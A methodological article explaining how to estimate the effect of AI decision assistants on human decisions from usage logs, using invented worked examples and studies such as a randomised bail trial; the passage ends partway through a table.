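# Estimating how much an AI assistant changes decisions from usage logs when operators chose whether to use it

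## Why comparing assisted and unassisted cases gives the wrong answer

An AI decision assistant gives a suggestion, a draft or a risk score to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists, judges at bail hearings and a large share of programmers use such tools. The organisation that deploys one usually keeps a log of which operator handled each case, whether the operator used the assistant, and how the case turned out. People use this log to estimate the assistant's uplift, which is the difference it made to decisions or their results compared with what would have happened without it.

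"Uplift" has no settled meaning in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word usually implies an improvement, and that the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to the help AI might give people who mean harm. Neither restriction is useful for analyzing usage logs. An assistant can also make decisions worse, in which case its uplift is negative.

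When operators chose whether to use the assistant, subtracting the success rate of unassisted cases from that of assisted cases can give a badly wrong estimate of the difference the assistant made, even one with the wrong sign. Defining that difference exactly helps explain why.

### Two results for every case

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, the case has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if she uses the assistant, and Y(0) is the result if she does not, with 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one. The uplift on the case is Y(1) − Y(0). The draft chapter *Causality* (Imbens and Rubin, 2010) lists four possibilities for a person with a headache who is considering an aspirin, and the same four apply to the radiologist: she is right only with the assistant, right only without it, right either way, or wrong either way. In the last two, the uplift is zero.

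A radiologist reads a mammogram once, so the log records her decision with the assistant, Y(1), or without it, Y(0), but never both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Having her read the image again next week with the other choice does not solve the problem, because she has already seen the image. Imbens and Rubin treat the same person at a different time as a different unit.

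The idea comes from crop trials. In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1923, English translation 1990), Jerzy Splawa-Neyman wanted to know which of several varieties would yield most on a field divided into plots. He imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot marked with the yield that variety would give there. Drawing a ball removes that plot's balls from all the other urns, because a farmer can sow a plot with only one variety. A usage log has the same structure, with one urn for decisions made with the assistant and one for decisions made without it. But the operator chooses which urn to draw from, often after looking closely at the case, instead of drawing at random as in Neyman's scheme.

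Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended potential outcomes to nonrandomised data. Rubin concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that using carefully controlled nonrandomised data is reasonable and necessary in many cases. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), however, Rubin recalls Neyman saying that he did not, in some sense, believe in statistical inference about causal effects outside randomised experiments.

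An analyst can't recover the uplift on a single case from a log, but may be able to estimate the average uplift. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a table with one row per case and two columns, Y(1) and Y(0), where the analyst sees only one value in each row. The average effect, or ATE, is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all rows. Calculating it requires only the mean of each column, and the two means can be estimated from different cases. Holland cautions that if the effect varies a lot from case to case, the average may be a poor guide to the effect on a particular case.

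Random assignment makes the visible cells in each column a fair sample of that column. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who received an algorithm's risk assessment at randomly selected bail hearings. It found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. According to the paper, its method also works on observational data, but only under an additional assumption, the second of the three below.

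### What has to be true of the log

Let A be 1 if the operator used the assistant on a case and 0 if not, let Y be the logged result, and let X be everything the log records about the case and the operator from before that choice. Estimating the average effect of A on Y from these requires three conditions.

Consistency, Y = Y(A), links the log to the potential outcomes. Where the operator used the assistant, the logged result is Y(1), and elsewhere it is Y(0). This can easily fail, because it requires "used the assistant" to mean one thing. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied AI Consult, a button in the patient records of a private clinic chain in Kenya that sends a visit's notes to a large language model. Clinicians could ask for a short summary, a long critique or a management plan, and in 43% of the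 visits where they used the tool they used it more than once. A yes/no flag records all these uses as the same value. As stated in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), consistency also assumes no spillover from one case to another. Eight people at the Kenyan clinics told the researchers that they learned from the tool, and a clinician who learns something on an assisted visit may do better on the next unassisted one.

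The second condition is that there is no hidden selection:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ A | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among cases that look the same in the log, the operator's choice must be unrelated to how the case would have turned out with or without the assistant. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes this as the treatment being as good as random once the covariates are fixed. Statisticians also call this condition ignorability, unconfoundedness or no unmeasured confounding. Analysts can't check it from the log alone, because they would need the outcomes missing from the table.

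The third condition is overlap, which means that 0 < e(X) < 1. Here e(X) is the propensity score, the probability that an operator uses the assistant on a case with logged features X. If operators used the assistant on every hard case, the log would contain no unassisted hard cases for comparison, and statistical adjustment could not replace them.

With all three in hand, fix one value of X, say hard cases. No hidden selection allows the analyst to replace the mean of Y(1) over all hard cases with its mean over the assisted ones. Consistency makes that the success rate in the log, and overlap guarantees that there are assisted cases to count. The same steps give the mean of Y(0) from the unassisted hard cases. Subtract, repeat for every value of X, and average over the mix of cases in the whole log:

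ATE = E_X[ E(Y | A = 1, X) − E(Y | A = 0, X) ]

Here E is a mean, and E_X is a mean over the values of X. The formula is much older than the theory behind it. Wang and colleagues trace it to 1844, when it was known in early epidemiology as "direct standardization".

### Ten thousand invented cases

Suppose an organisation has a log of 10,000 cases, and a later check has marked every decision right or wrong. The log labels each case as routine or hard before the operator decides whether to use the assistant, and it contains no other relevant information. The counts below are invented.

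| Kind of case | Cases | Assisted | Correct when assisted | Correct when unassisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,000 | 1,200 (20%) | 1,104 of 1,200 (92%) | 4,320 of 4,800 (90%) | +2 points |
| Hard | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 1,960 of 2,800 (70%) | 720 of 1,200 (60%) | +10 points |
| All | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 3,064 of 4,000 (76.6%) | 5,040 of 6,000 (84.0%) | −7.4 points |

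Accuracy is higher with the assistant on routine cases and much higher on hard ones, but an analyst who looks only at the bottom row will report that the assistant lowers accuracy by 7.4 points. The standard error of the raw gap is about 0.8 points, so this wrong answer is already highly statistically significant, and a bigger log would only make it more so.

The two percentages in the bottom row are averages over different mixes of cases. Hard cases make up 70% of the assisted group, so its success rate is 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 70 = 76.6. They make up only 20% of the unassisted group, so its success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84.0. Wang and colleagues write the raw comparison the same way, taking the first mean over the assisted mix and the second over the unassisted mix. The formula for the ATE uses one mix for both means.

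Holland calls the raw difference the "prima facie causal effect" and shows why it can differ from the true effect. If the effect is the same for every unit, the raw difference equals that effect plus the gap between what the two groups would have scored without treatment. The effect varies in the invented log, but the same breakdown holds if the first term is the average gain on the assisted cases. Judging by the unassisted cases, operators on their own would have got about 69% of the assisted cases right (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60), compared with 84% of the unassisted cases. The assisted group therefore started 15 points behind because it contained more hard cases. The assistant made up 7.6 of those points, and the remaining 7.4 appear as harm in the raw comparison.

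The difficulty of a case affects both the choice to use the assistant and the result, which is called confounding. When confounding is strong enough to reverse the sign of the comparison, it is called Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper, although Pearson and Yule had described it around 1900. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives a well-known medical case, in which open surgery for kidney stones was compared with a less invasive procedure through the skin. Open surgery did better on small stones (93.1% success against 86.7%) and on large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but worse overall (78.0% against 82.6%), because about three quarters of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, had open surgery, compared with about a quarter of those with small stones.

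### Do operators really take the hard cases to the assistant?

There is decent evidence that people use an assistant more on harder cases. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people short tasks with easy and difficult versions, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five. Participants who could choose whether to use a chatbot used it on 57% of the difficult versions and 38% of the easy ones. That gap is smaller than in the invented example (70% and 20%), but even the difficult tasks took under five minutes, so the range of difficulty was narrow.

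In the same work, participants who chose to use AI reported slightly more mental effort than those who chose to work alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). In a further study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, and the AI group reported clearly less effort (1.74 against 2.36). Participants choosing AI for harder tasks would produce this pattern, but the two studies may differ in other ways, so selection may not explain all of it.

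Clinicians at the Kenyan clinics also chose when to use the tool. Across 258,106 visits in eight months of 2024, they used AI Consult in 21.7%, mainly for challenging or unclear cases, and they might not use it when a case looked familiar. Timing is a second source of confounding. Use rose from 4% to 47% over the period, so assisted visits come disproportionately from the later months, and anything else that changed at the clinics in the meantime will look like an effect of the tool. One clinician credited the system with better patient satisfaction. Monthly satisfaction scores did rise from 73% in February to 78% in September, with a dip to 70% in June, but the fact that scores and use both rose doesn't show what caused the improvement.

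### What the adjusted figure still assumes

To correct the comparison in the invented log, we take the difference within each kind of case and average the two differences, weighting each by that kind's share of the 10,000 cases. This gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = +5.2 points. If operators used the assistant on every case, 83.2% of decisions would be right, compared with 78.0% if they never used it. Weighting each case by one over the probability of the choice the operator made gives the same answer.

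Two of the three conditions seem to hold in this example. There is overlap, because operators used the assistant on 20% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones, and there is consistency, because the example has one assistant, one way of using it and no spillover. The estimate then depends on the third condition, that there is no hidden selection within each kind of case. It uses the 60% success rate on the 1,200 unassisted hard cases as the rate operators would have achieved alone on the 2,800 hard cases they took to the assistant. That is right only if the two sets of hard cases were alike and the operators handling them were too.

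An operator looking at a case knows much more about it than that it is labelled "hard". At the Kenyan clinics, the decision to use AI Consult depended partly on how confident the clinician felt. The system logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed had fields for the clinic, the date, the prompt and the clinician's feedback, but none for confidence or case difficulty. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, expect clinicians to turn to AI for complex or ill-defined problems, and cite earlier work in which clinicians were generally accurate at recognising problems at or beyond the limits of their expertise. If that holds for operators in general, their choices reflect information about the likely result that is missing from the log. The figure of +5.2 would be too low if operators handled the hard cases they felt sure of without the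 assistant, and too high if they skipped the assistant because they were in a hurry and made more mistakes for the same reason.

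## Deciding which effect to estimate

Suppose the invented log has no hidden selection, so the gains of 2 points on routine cases and 10 points on hard ones are real. An analyst can still report several different effects, depending on which cases go into the average. An organisation may also want to know something other than the gain in accuracy, such as how many decisions the assistant changed. In a setting like bail, where nobody can check every decision afterwards, it isn't obvious how to measure a gain in accuracy.

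### Which cases to average over

| Average | Weight on routine cases | Weight on hard cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases (ATE) | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 points |
| The 4,000 assisted cases (ATT) | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points |
| The 6,000 unassisted cases | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points |
| Overlap-weighted (ATO) | 53% | 47% | 0.533 × 2 + 0.467 × 10 = 5.7 points |

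Operators in the log got 8,104 of the 10,000 decisions right. Withdrawing the assistant would affect only the 4,000 cases on which they used it, so the relevant effect is the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), which is 7.6 percentage points. Operators would get 304 fewer decisions right, and accuracy would fall from 81.0% to 78.0%. Extending the assistant to the other 6,000 cases would have a smaller average effect on those cases, 3.6 points, because most of them are routine. Operators would get 216 more decisions right, and accuracy would rise to 83.2%.

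The ATE covers both groups. It is the difference between using the assistant on every case and using it on none, which here is 520 right decisions, or 5.2 points. It suits an organisation with a similar caseload that has no assistant and is considering making one compulsory. For the organisation that produced this log, 5.2 points would overstate the gain from a mandate, because it includes 304 right decisions that the organisation already gets.

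Separate estimates for each kind of case can be more useful than any of the averages. Extending the assistant would gain 216 decisions, 120 of them from the 1,200 unassisted hard cases. Requiring it only on hard cases would secure more than half the gain with a fifth of the extra use.

The ATO is harder to match to a decision. It weights each kind of case by the number of cases times the share assisted times the share unassisted, which gives 960 for routine cases and 840 for hard ones. The result describes the cases on which operators were divided, so it might inform a guideline for such cases. Analysts like it mostly because it relies on the part of the log where both groups are well represented. It is close to the ATE here only by coincidence. If operators had used the assistant on 98% of hard cases instead of 70%, the weight on hard cases would drop from 840 to 78 and the ATO would be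 2.6 points, while the ATE would still be 5.2.

Estimating the ATT also requires less from the log than estimating the ATE. It requires unassisted cases that resemble each assisted one, but not assisted cases that resemble each unassisted one. If operators never opened the assistant on some trivial kind of case, the ATT would give those cases no weight, but estimating the ATE would require guessing what effect the assistant would have had on them.

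Anyone forecasting the effect of extending the assistant also has to assume that it would work as well for operators who have to use it as for those who chose to. The effect may also depend on how often operators see it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations as she sees them for a larger share of her cases. For such a judge, showing recommendations in all cases instead of 40% would change the effect per case as well as the number of cases affected.

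### Access and use

Organisations usually control access to an assistant and let operators decide when to use it. In the invented log, everyone has access and uses the assistant on 40% of cases. If access makes no difference to cases where the operator doesn't open the assistant, the effect of access is 0.4 × 7.6, or about 3 points averaged over all cases. This is the figure to compare with the price of a licence. It is a poor measure of how good the assistant is when used, since a gain of 30 points on a tenth of cases would also average 3 points.

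The Dane County bail trial measured the effect of access, since Ben-Michael and colleagues define the treatment as providing the risk score, whatever the judge then did with it. The prosecuting and defence attorneys also had the score at the same hearings, according to the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024). So the trial compares a courtroom that has the score with one that doesn't.

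Past use can also affect cases on which the operator works alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that a trial of an assistant might measure after people have made many decisions:

- The global effect compares people who have had the assistant on every decision with people who have never had it.
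- The immediate effect compares people who get it for the first time now with people who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares people who have had it all along with people who get it for the first time now. Adding it to the immediate effect gives the global effect.
- The skilling effect compares people who had it until now and have just lost it with people who never had it. A negative value means that they have lost skill.

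An assistant can help at first and then help less, which makes the immediate effect positive and the habituation effect negative. Wang and Baiocchi suggest two possible reasons: people come to accept whatever the tool recommends, or they come to ignore it. Researchers can't distinguish between these from the average alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure in any way.

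The immediate loss from withdrawing an assistant is the global effect (always having it compared with never having had it) minus the skilling effect (having lost it compared with never having had it). If operators who always have the assistant score 5 points higher than operators who never had it, and score 2 points lower than that group when they lose it, withdrawing it lowers their scores by 7 points, at least until they recover the skill. In a usage log, most unassisted decisions come from people who have used the assistant on other cases, so their results already include some gain or loss of skill. Comparing assisted with unassisted decisions in the log is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of withdrawal, but a worse guide for an organisation whose staff have never had an assistant.

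### How many decisions changed

Let D(1) be the decision an operator would make on a case with the assistant and D(0) the decision without it. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) calls the share of cases in which the two differ, P(D(1) ≠ D(0)), the switching rate. It measures the assistant's influence but not whether that influence was good.

A log can record switching directly if operators enter a tentative answer before they see the assistant's suggestion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases when they received algorithmic advice. But asking for a tentative answer may itself change how people decide, since they have to think the case through and commit to an answer first. The measured rate might not hold for operators who see the suggestion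 immediately.

When logs hold only one decision per case, as most do, even a perfect randomised trial can't measure the share of decisions that changed. Suppose judges set cash bail in 25% of hearings with a risk score and in 25% without one. The score may have changed no decisions, or it may have moved cash bail from one quarter of the defendants to an entirely different quarter. The trial would produce the same two percentages in both cases.

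The two percentages do set limits. Call the rate of cash bail p₁ with the score and p₀ without it, and let q be the share of cases that would get cash bail both ways. The score then adds cash bail in p₁ − q of cases and removes it in p₀ − q, so

P(D(1) ≠ D(0)) = p₁ + p₀ − 2q

The overlap q can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be below zero, or below p₁ + p₀ − 1 if the rates add up to more than 100%. Putting the largest and smallest possible q into the equation gives

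|p₁ − p₀| ≤ P(D(1) ≠ D(0)) ≤ min(p₁ + p₀, 2 − p₁ − p₀)

Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts for 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County show how wide these limits can be. The alternative to cash bail was a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The researchers had the score's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

| Score recommends | Cash bail set without the score | Cash bail set with the score | Fewest decisions changed | Most decisions changed |
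|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (64.1% of cases) | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Cash bail (35.9% of cases) | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| All cases, not separated | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | 0.4% | 50.9% |

Judging by the bottom row alone, the score may have changed between 0.4% and 50.9% of decisions. Someone who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail might conclude that judges ignored the score.

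The upper rows rule that out, if we take the observed rates at face value. Cash bail became less common where the score advised against it and more common where the score advised it, and these changes nearly cancel in the total. Averaging the two groups' minimums, weighted by their share of cases, gives 0.641 × 3.4 + 0.359 × 8.3, or about 5.2%. The maximum stays at 50.9% because in both groups it is the sum of the two rates, and the weighted average of those sums equals the overall sum. Separating the cases would lower the maximum only if the rates in some group added to more than 100%.

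The minimum of 5% is an estimate. It is close to the rise in agreement between judge and score, which Ben-Michael and colleagues put at 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Chance also tends to raise such minimums, because the formula counts a random difference in either direction as change. If we also assume that the score never moved a judge away from what it recommended, then it changed about 5% of decisions, rather than at least 5%. This assumption seems plausible for most cases, but a judge who distrusted the score could have reacted against it.

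Dividing the cases into smaller groups can raise the minimum further. The score rates the risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6. Among people rated 5, Griffin and colleagues found in the full trial that 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't, which implies that the score changed at least 13% of decisions in that group.

The same limits apply to right and wrong results. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that data can determine the share of people for whom a change turns a good outcome into a bad one only in special cases, such as when every person of a given kind has the same outcome under one of the two options. In the invented log, operators working with the assistant get 8% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones wrong. The assistant could be causing at most all of these errors, which make up 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 30, or 16.8%, of all cases.

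The average gain of 5.2 points could therefore come from an assistant that corrects 520 decisions and spoils none, or from one that corrects 2,200 and spoils 1,680. The difference would matter greatly to the people affected, and an organisation that believed it had the second would have good reason to look for the cases where the assistant does damage. More data of the same kind wouldn't help to tell the two apart, but better information about each case might, because the analyst could then work out the limits separately for more kinds of case.

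### Measuring quality when the right answer is hidden

The invented log comes with a check that marked every decision right or wrong, but bail hearings have no such check. Ben-Michael and colleagues judge a decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail is correct if the person would have been arrested for a new crime, and a mistake otherwise. But the court learns how a person behaves on a signature bond only if the judge grants one. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being evaluated determine which of the right answers anyone can see.

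A judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who is later arrested. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested without it. Only false negatives show up in the records, so nobody can calculate the misclassification rate, which counts both kinds of error, for judges with or without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can still measure how much the misclassification rate differs between judges with the score and judges without it.

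An invented trial with 1,000 hearings in each group shows how:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later arrested (false negative) | 190 | 170 |
| Signature bond, not arrested (true negative) | 560 | 570 |
| Cash bail (right answer unknown) | 250 | 260 |

Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond either got one, and is a true negative, or got cash bail, and is a false positive. Random assignment makes the number of such people the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if true negatives rise by 10, false positives must fall by 10. False negatives also fall by 20, so errors fall by 30 in total.

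The number of people who would have stayed out of trouble drops out of the calculation. If it was 700 in each group, there were 140 false positives without the score and 130 with it, and total errors went from 330 to 300. If it was 800, total errors went from 430 to 400. The difference is 30 in both cases. Writing FN and TN for the shares of false and true negatives, with 1 for hearings with the score and 0 for hearings without it, the general result is

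change in misclassification = (FN₁ − FN₀) − (TN₁ − TN₀)

The version published in *PNAS* in September 2025 has a sign error in the step that leads to this result, but the theorem is correct.

This counts both errors equally. If a needless cash bail is ℓ times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest, we multiply the second bracket by ℓ. In the invented trial both errors become rarer, so the score helps whatever the value of ℓ. When one error becomes rarer and the other more common, whether the score helps depends on ℓ, which we can't estimate from the data.

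The argument also depends on the score affecting people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the single-blind condition, because an arrestee who doesn't know whether the judge had the score can't react to it. A judge who told the arrestee about a high score would violate this condition, and a defence attorney who saw the score and warned the client to take the court date seriously might too. Defence attorneys in Dane County did see the score, but that doesn't show that any of them gave such a warning.

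### What the Dane County trial found

The judge's accuracy also did not improve significantly when false negatives and false positives were considered separately, whether the outcome was a new crime, a new violent crime or a failure to appear in court. The analysis used interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final result.

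They also asked whether the score would do better without a judge. The score alone didn't decide any hearing in the trial, so they could only put limits on the answer, much like the limits on changed decisions. The score alone would have imposed more needless cash bail. With new crime as the outcome, the judge's own decisions were preferable if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. The score alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. They then searched for cases in which a judge should see the score, and found an advantage only where several risk ratings were high. Showing the score only in those cases would lower the misclassification rate by about 0.01 compared with never showing it.

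The final report, by Griffin and colleagues, is consistent with the interim findings. Decisions moved modestly towards the score's recommendations, but 28% of people were arrested for new criminal activity when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference well within chance. Time in jail before the case was resolved and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. An evaluation that measured only the score's influence on decisions would have found an effect without showing that these outcomes hadn't changed significantly.

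Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may not have been good at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and bail itself may deter very few people. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

The second explanation exposes a weakness in the definition of a correct decision. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have been arrested on a signature bond, even if that person would have been arrested on cash bail too. If the 5% estimate is right, many "correct" cash bail decisions did not prevent an arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their framework uses only the outcome on a signature bond, and say that using the outcomes under both decisions generally requires stronger assumptions.

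In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) make those assumptions. They distinguish people who would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decides, people for whom cash bail would prevent a crime, people for whom it would cause one, and people who would offend either way. An evaluator can then give each decision a separate value for each group. This requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded information, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the person would behave. That would be hard to believe in most courts. But in their trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in Utah, judges made the initial decision from files without a live hearing, and the researchers obtained the material the judges had seen, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests.

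### Using the framework on a log

When nobody randomised the recommendations, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method assumes overlap, the single-blind condition, no hidden selection and no spillover between cases. No hidden selection here means that, among cases with the same logged features, whether the judge got a recommendation is unrelated to what the recommendation said, to the decisions the judge would have made with and without it, and to how the person would have behaved.

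The method allows the judge's final decisions to depend on information missing from the log. For example, a judge may grant a signature bond because of something a defendant says in court that no record mentions. This isn't a problem because the method never treats people who got cash bail as comparable to people who didn't.

The advantage largely disappears when operators choose whether to use the assistant. If a judge opens the score only for defendants who worry her, fewer people in the assisted hearings than in the unassisted ones would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so the number that cancelled in the invented trial no longer cancels. What she noticed about a defendant can affect her bail decision without biasing the comparison, but if it also affects whether she opens the score, the log has to record it. If someone else controlled access to the score, an analyst may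 do better to study the effect of access. For example, a clerk might have added the score to some files and not others for reasons unrelated to the defendants.

The single-blind condition can fail in ordinary deployments too. A clinician may prescribe the same drug with or without an assistant but explain it better after reading the assistant's notes, and the patient may recover faster as a result. The assistant has improved the outcome without changing the recorded decision. Comparing patients' outcomes directly would capture that improvement if there is no hidden selection. A method that assumes the assistant affects outcomes only through the decision would wrongly count the improvement as a difference in the quality of prescribing.

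## Turning the usage log into data that can be analysed

An assistant's log usually records only the cases where someone used the assistant. For the invented organisation, it would hold 4,000 cases with a success rate of 76.6%, and no unassisted cases to compare them with. The analyst has to build the full table of 10,000 cases from other systems. Ordinary-looking choices in building that table can make the estimate badly wrong, even without hidden selection.

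### Writing down the experiment first

Epidemiologists face the same task with insurance claims and hospital records. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend first describing the randomised experiment that would answer the question (the "target trial"), then copying each part of it as closely as the data allow. They list seven parts, which are filled in here for the invented log.

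| Part | The experiment | The copy made from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Routine and hard cases whose operator has access to the assistant | Every such case in the organisation's case system, assisted or not |
| Strategies | Use the assistant, or decide without any AI tool | The assistant's log has a matching entry, or has none |
| Assignment | A coin toss for each case | The operator's choice, treated as random among cases of the same kind |
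| Follow-up | From the opening of the case to the later check | The same two dates |
| Outcome | Right or wrong, judged by someone who doesn't know which strategy applied | The mark from the later check |
| Comparison | Success rate if operators always use the assistant, minus the rate if they never do | The same |
| Analysis | Subtract one group's rate from the other's | Subtract within each kind of case, then average over all 10,000 |

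In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (*JAMA*, September 2025), Cashin, Hansford and colleagues present TARGET, a 21-item checklist that covers both the experiment researchers would ideally run and how they imitated it with observational data. They also strongly recommend a diagram showing how many people the researchers assessed, found eligible and put in each group. For a usage log, such a diagram would show, for example, that a join had lost a third of the cases because the identifiers didn't match.

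An analysis that carefully copies a trial's design still lacks random assignment. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" for this reason, and TARGET itself warns against the phrase "emulated trial", which readers might take to mean a real one. Copying the design does prevent errors that analysts would otherwise introduce, and these errors are common. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 drug studies in which 70% had at least one.

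Few analysts can settle the protocol before they look at the data. For example, they may discover that one office never records difficulty, and change the eligibility rules. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) warns that confidence intervals may then be wrong, because the same data were used to choose the protocol and estimate the effect. Analysts can avoid this by settling the protocol on one part of the data and estimating the effect on the rest. With a usage log, it makes sense to split by operator, so that one person's habits don't influence both parts.

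### Which rows belong in the table

The table should start from a list of everything on which someone could have used the assistant. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used such a list in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI. To find out who took up Copilot CLI, they started with all employees who had software engineering job titles and removed those who had been offered Claude Code. Earlier studies looked for traces of AI in public code and had to treat everyone without a trace as a non-user. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the list of eligible engineers the "missing denominator" of that work.

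Eligibility can depend only on facts known when follow-up starts, because an experimenter could not use later facts when assigning people to groups. In their study of output, Murphy-Hill and colleagues included only engineers who had merged at least two pull requests (changes accepted into the shared code) in a four-week period before the rollout, which meets this rule. But their comparison group breaks it because it consists of engineers who never used either tool, which nobody could know until the study period ended. If some engineers took up a tool in March because their workload had jumped, they would drop out of the comparison group. The engineers left in it would show too little growth in output, and the tools would look better than they were.

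Grouping people by how much they used a tool causes a similar problem. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reviews tools that draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. One study it covers reported 28.8% less documentation time among 19 clinicians who used the tool in more than 60% of their visits. Clinicians for whom the tool saved no time had little reason to use it that often. In a group of 3,442 physicians, note-writing time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users, so it fell by only 0.2 minutes more for users.

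Long-standing users are also a selected group, because people who did badly with the tool may have given it up. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found less heart disease among women already on hormone therapy than among women who weren't. A reanalysis of the same data compared women just starting the therapy with women not starting it, and found a higher risk among the starters, as a randomised trial had.

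Each row should normally represent the unit for which the operator chooses whether to use the assistant, which for most decision assistants is a case. Sessions are a poor substitute because a clinician who leaves one chat window open all morning may have a single session for a dozen patients. Operator-weeks are useful when the work doesn't divide into cases or when the log can't link use to a particular case, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues use engineer-weeks for much of their analysis. But a weekly row doesn't show which tasks the operator used the assistant for. The number of days of use in a week also partly measures attendance, since someone on leave for three days has fewer days on which to use the tool and will probably finish less work.

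Whatever the unit of analysis, rows from the same operator tend to be similar. Standard errors that don't account for this will usually be too small, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues cluster theirs by engineer.

### What counts as use

"Used the assistant" could mean that the operator had access to it, opened it, saw its output or followed its output. Access is the relevant definition for deciding whether to buy licences. Opening the assistant is the operator's own choice, and is usually the best definition for estimating the effect of use. Defining use as seeing output would count the most complicated cases as unassisted if the assistant tends to time out on long files. Counting a failed request as use is safer, because operators who rely on the assistant will encounter such failures too.

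Whether an operator follows the output is itself a result of using the assistant, because the operator has read the suggestion, compared it with the case and judged whether it is right. In the invented log, operators got 1,960 of the 2,800 assisted hard cases right. Suppose they followed the output in 2,000 of those cases and were right in 1,600 (80%), and overrode it in the other 800 and were right in 360 (45%). Comparing only the followed cases with the unassisted hard cases, where the success rate was 60%, gives an apparent gain of 20 points, twice the real one. If the analyst also moves the overridden cases into the unassisted group, that group's success rate falls to 1,080 of 2,000, or 54%, and the apparent gain rises to 26 points.

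Logs often contain this definition implicitly. For an older version of Copilot, built into the code editor, Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted a day as active if the engineer accepted a suggestion or sent a chat message. They used this measure only to describe engineers' habits before the rollout, where it causes no problem. As a measure of treatment, it would leave out an engineer who read suggestions all day, rejected every one and sent no chat messages.

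### Only what the operator knew before choosing

The features X used for adjustment must be fixed before the operator chooses whether to use the assistant. Difficulty labels, queue length and the operator's past accuracy are suitable if the log stores their values at that moment. Time spent on the case, the number of prompts and any difficulty rating entered afterwards are unsuitable because the assistant may have affected them.

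Suppose that half of the invented hard cases become straightforward once the operator has found the relevant document, and the other half remain complicated. The log doesn't record which kind each case is, and the difference doesn't affect whether operators use the assistant.

| Hard cases | Right alone | Right with the assistant | Time alone | Time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 80% | 90% | Over 10 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
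| Tangled | 40% | 50% | Over 10 minutes | Over 10 minutes |
| Both | 60% | 70% | | |

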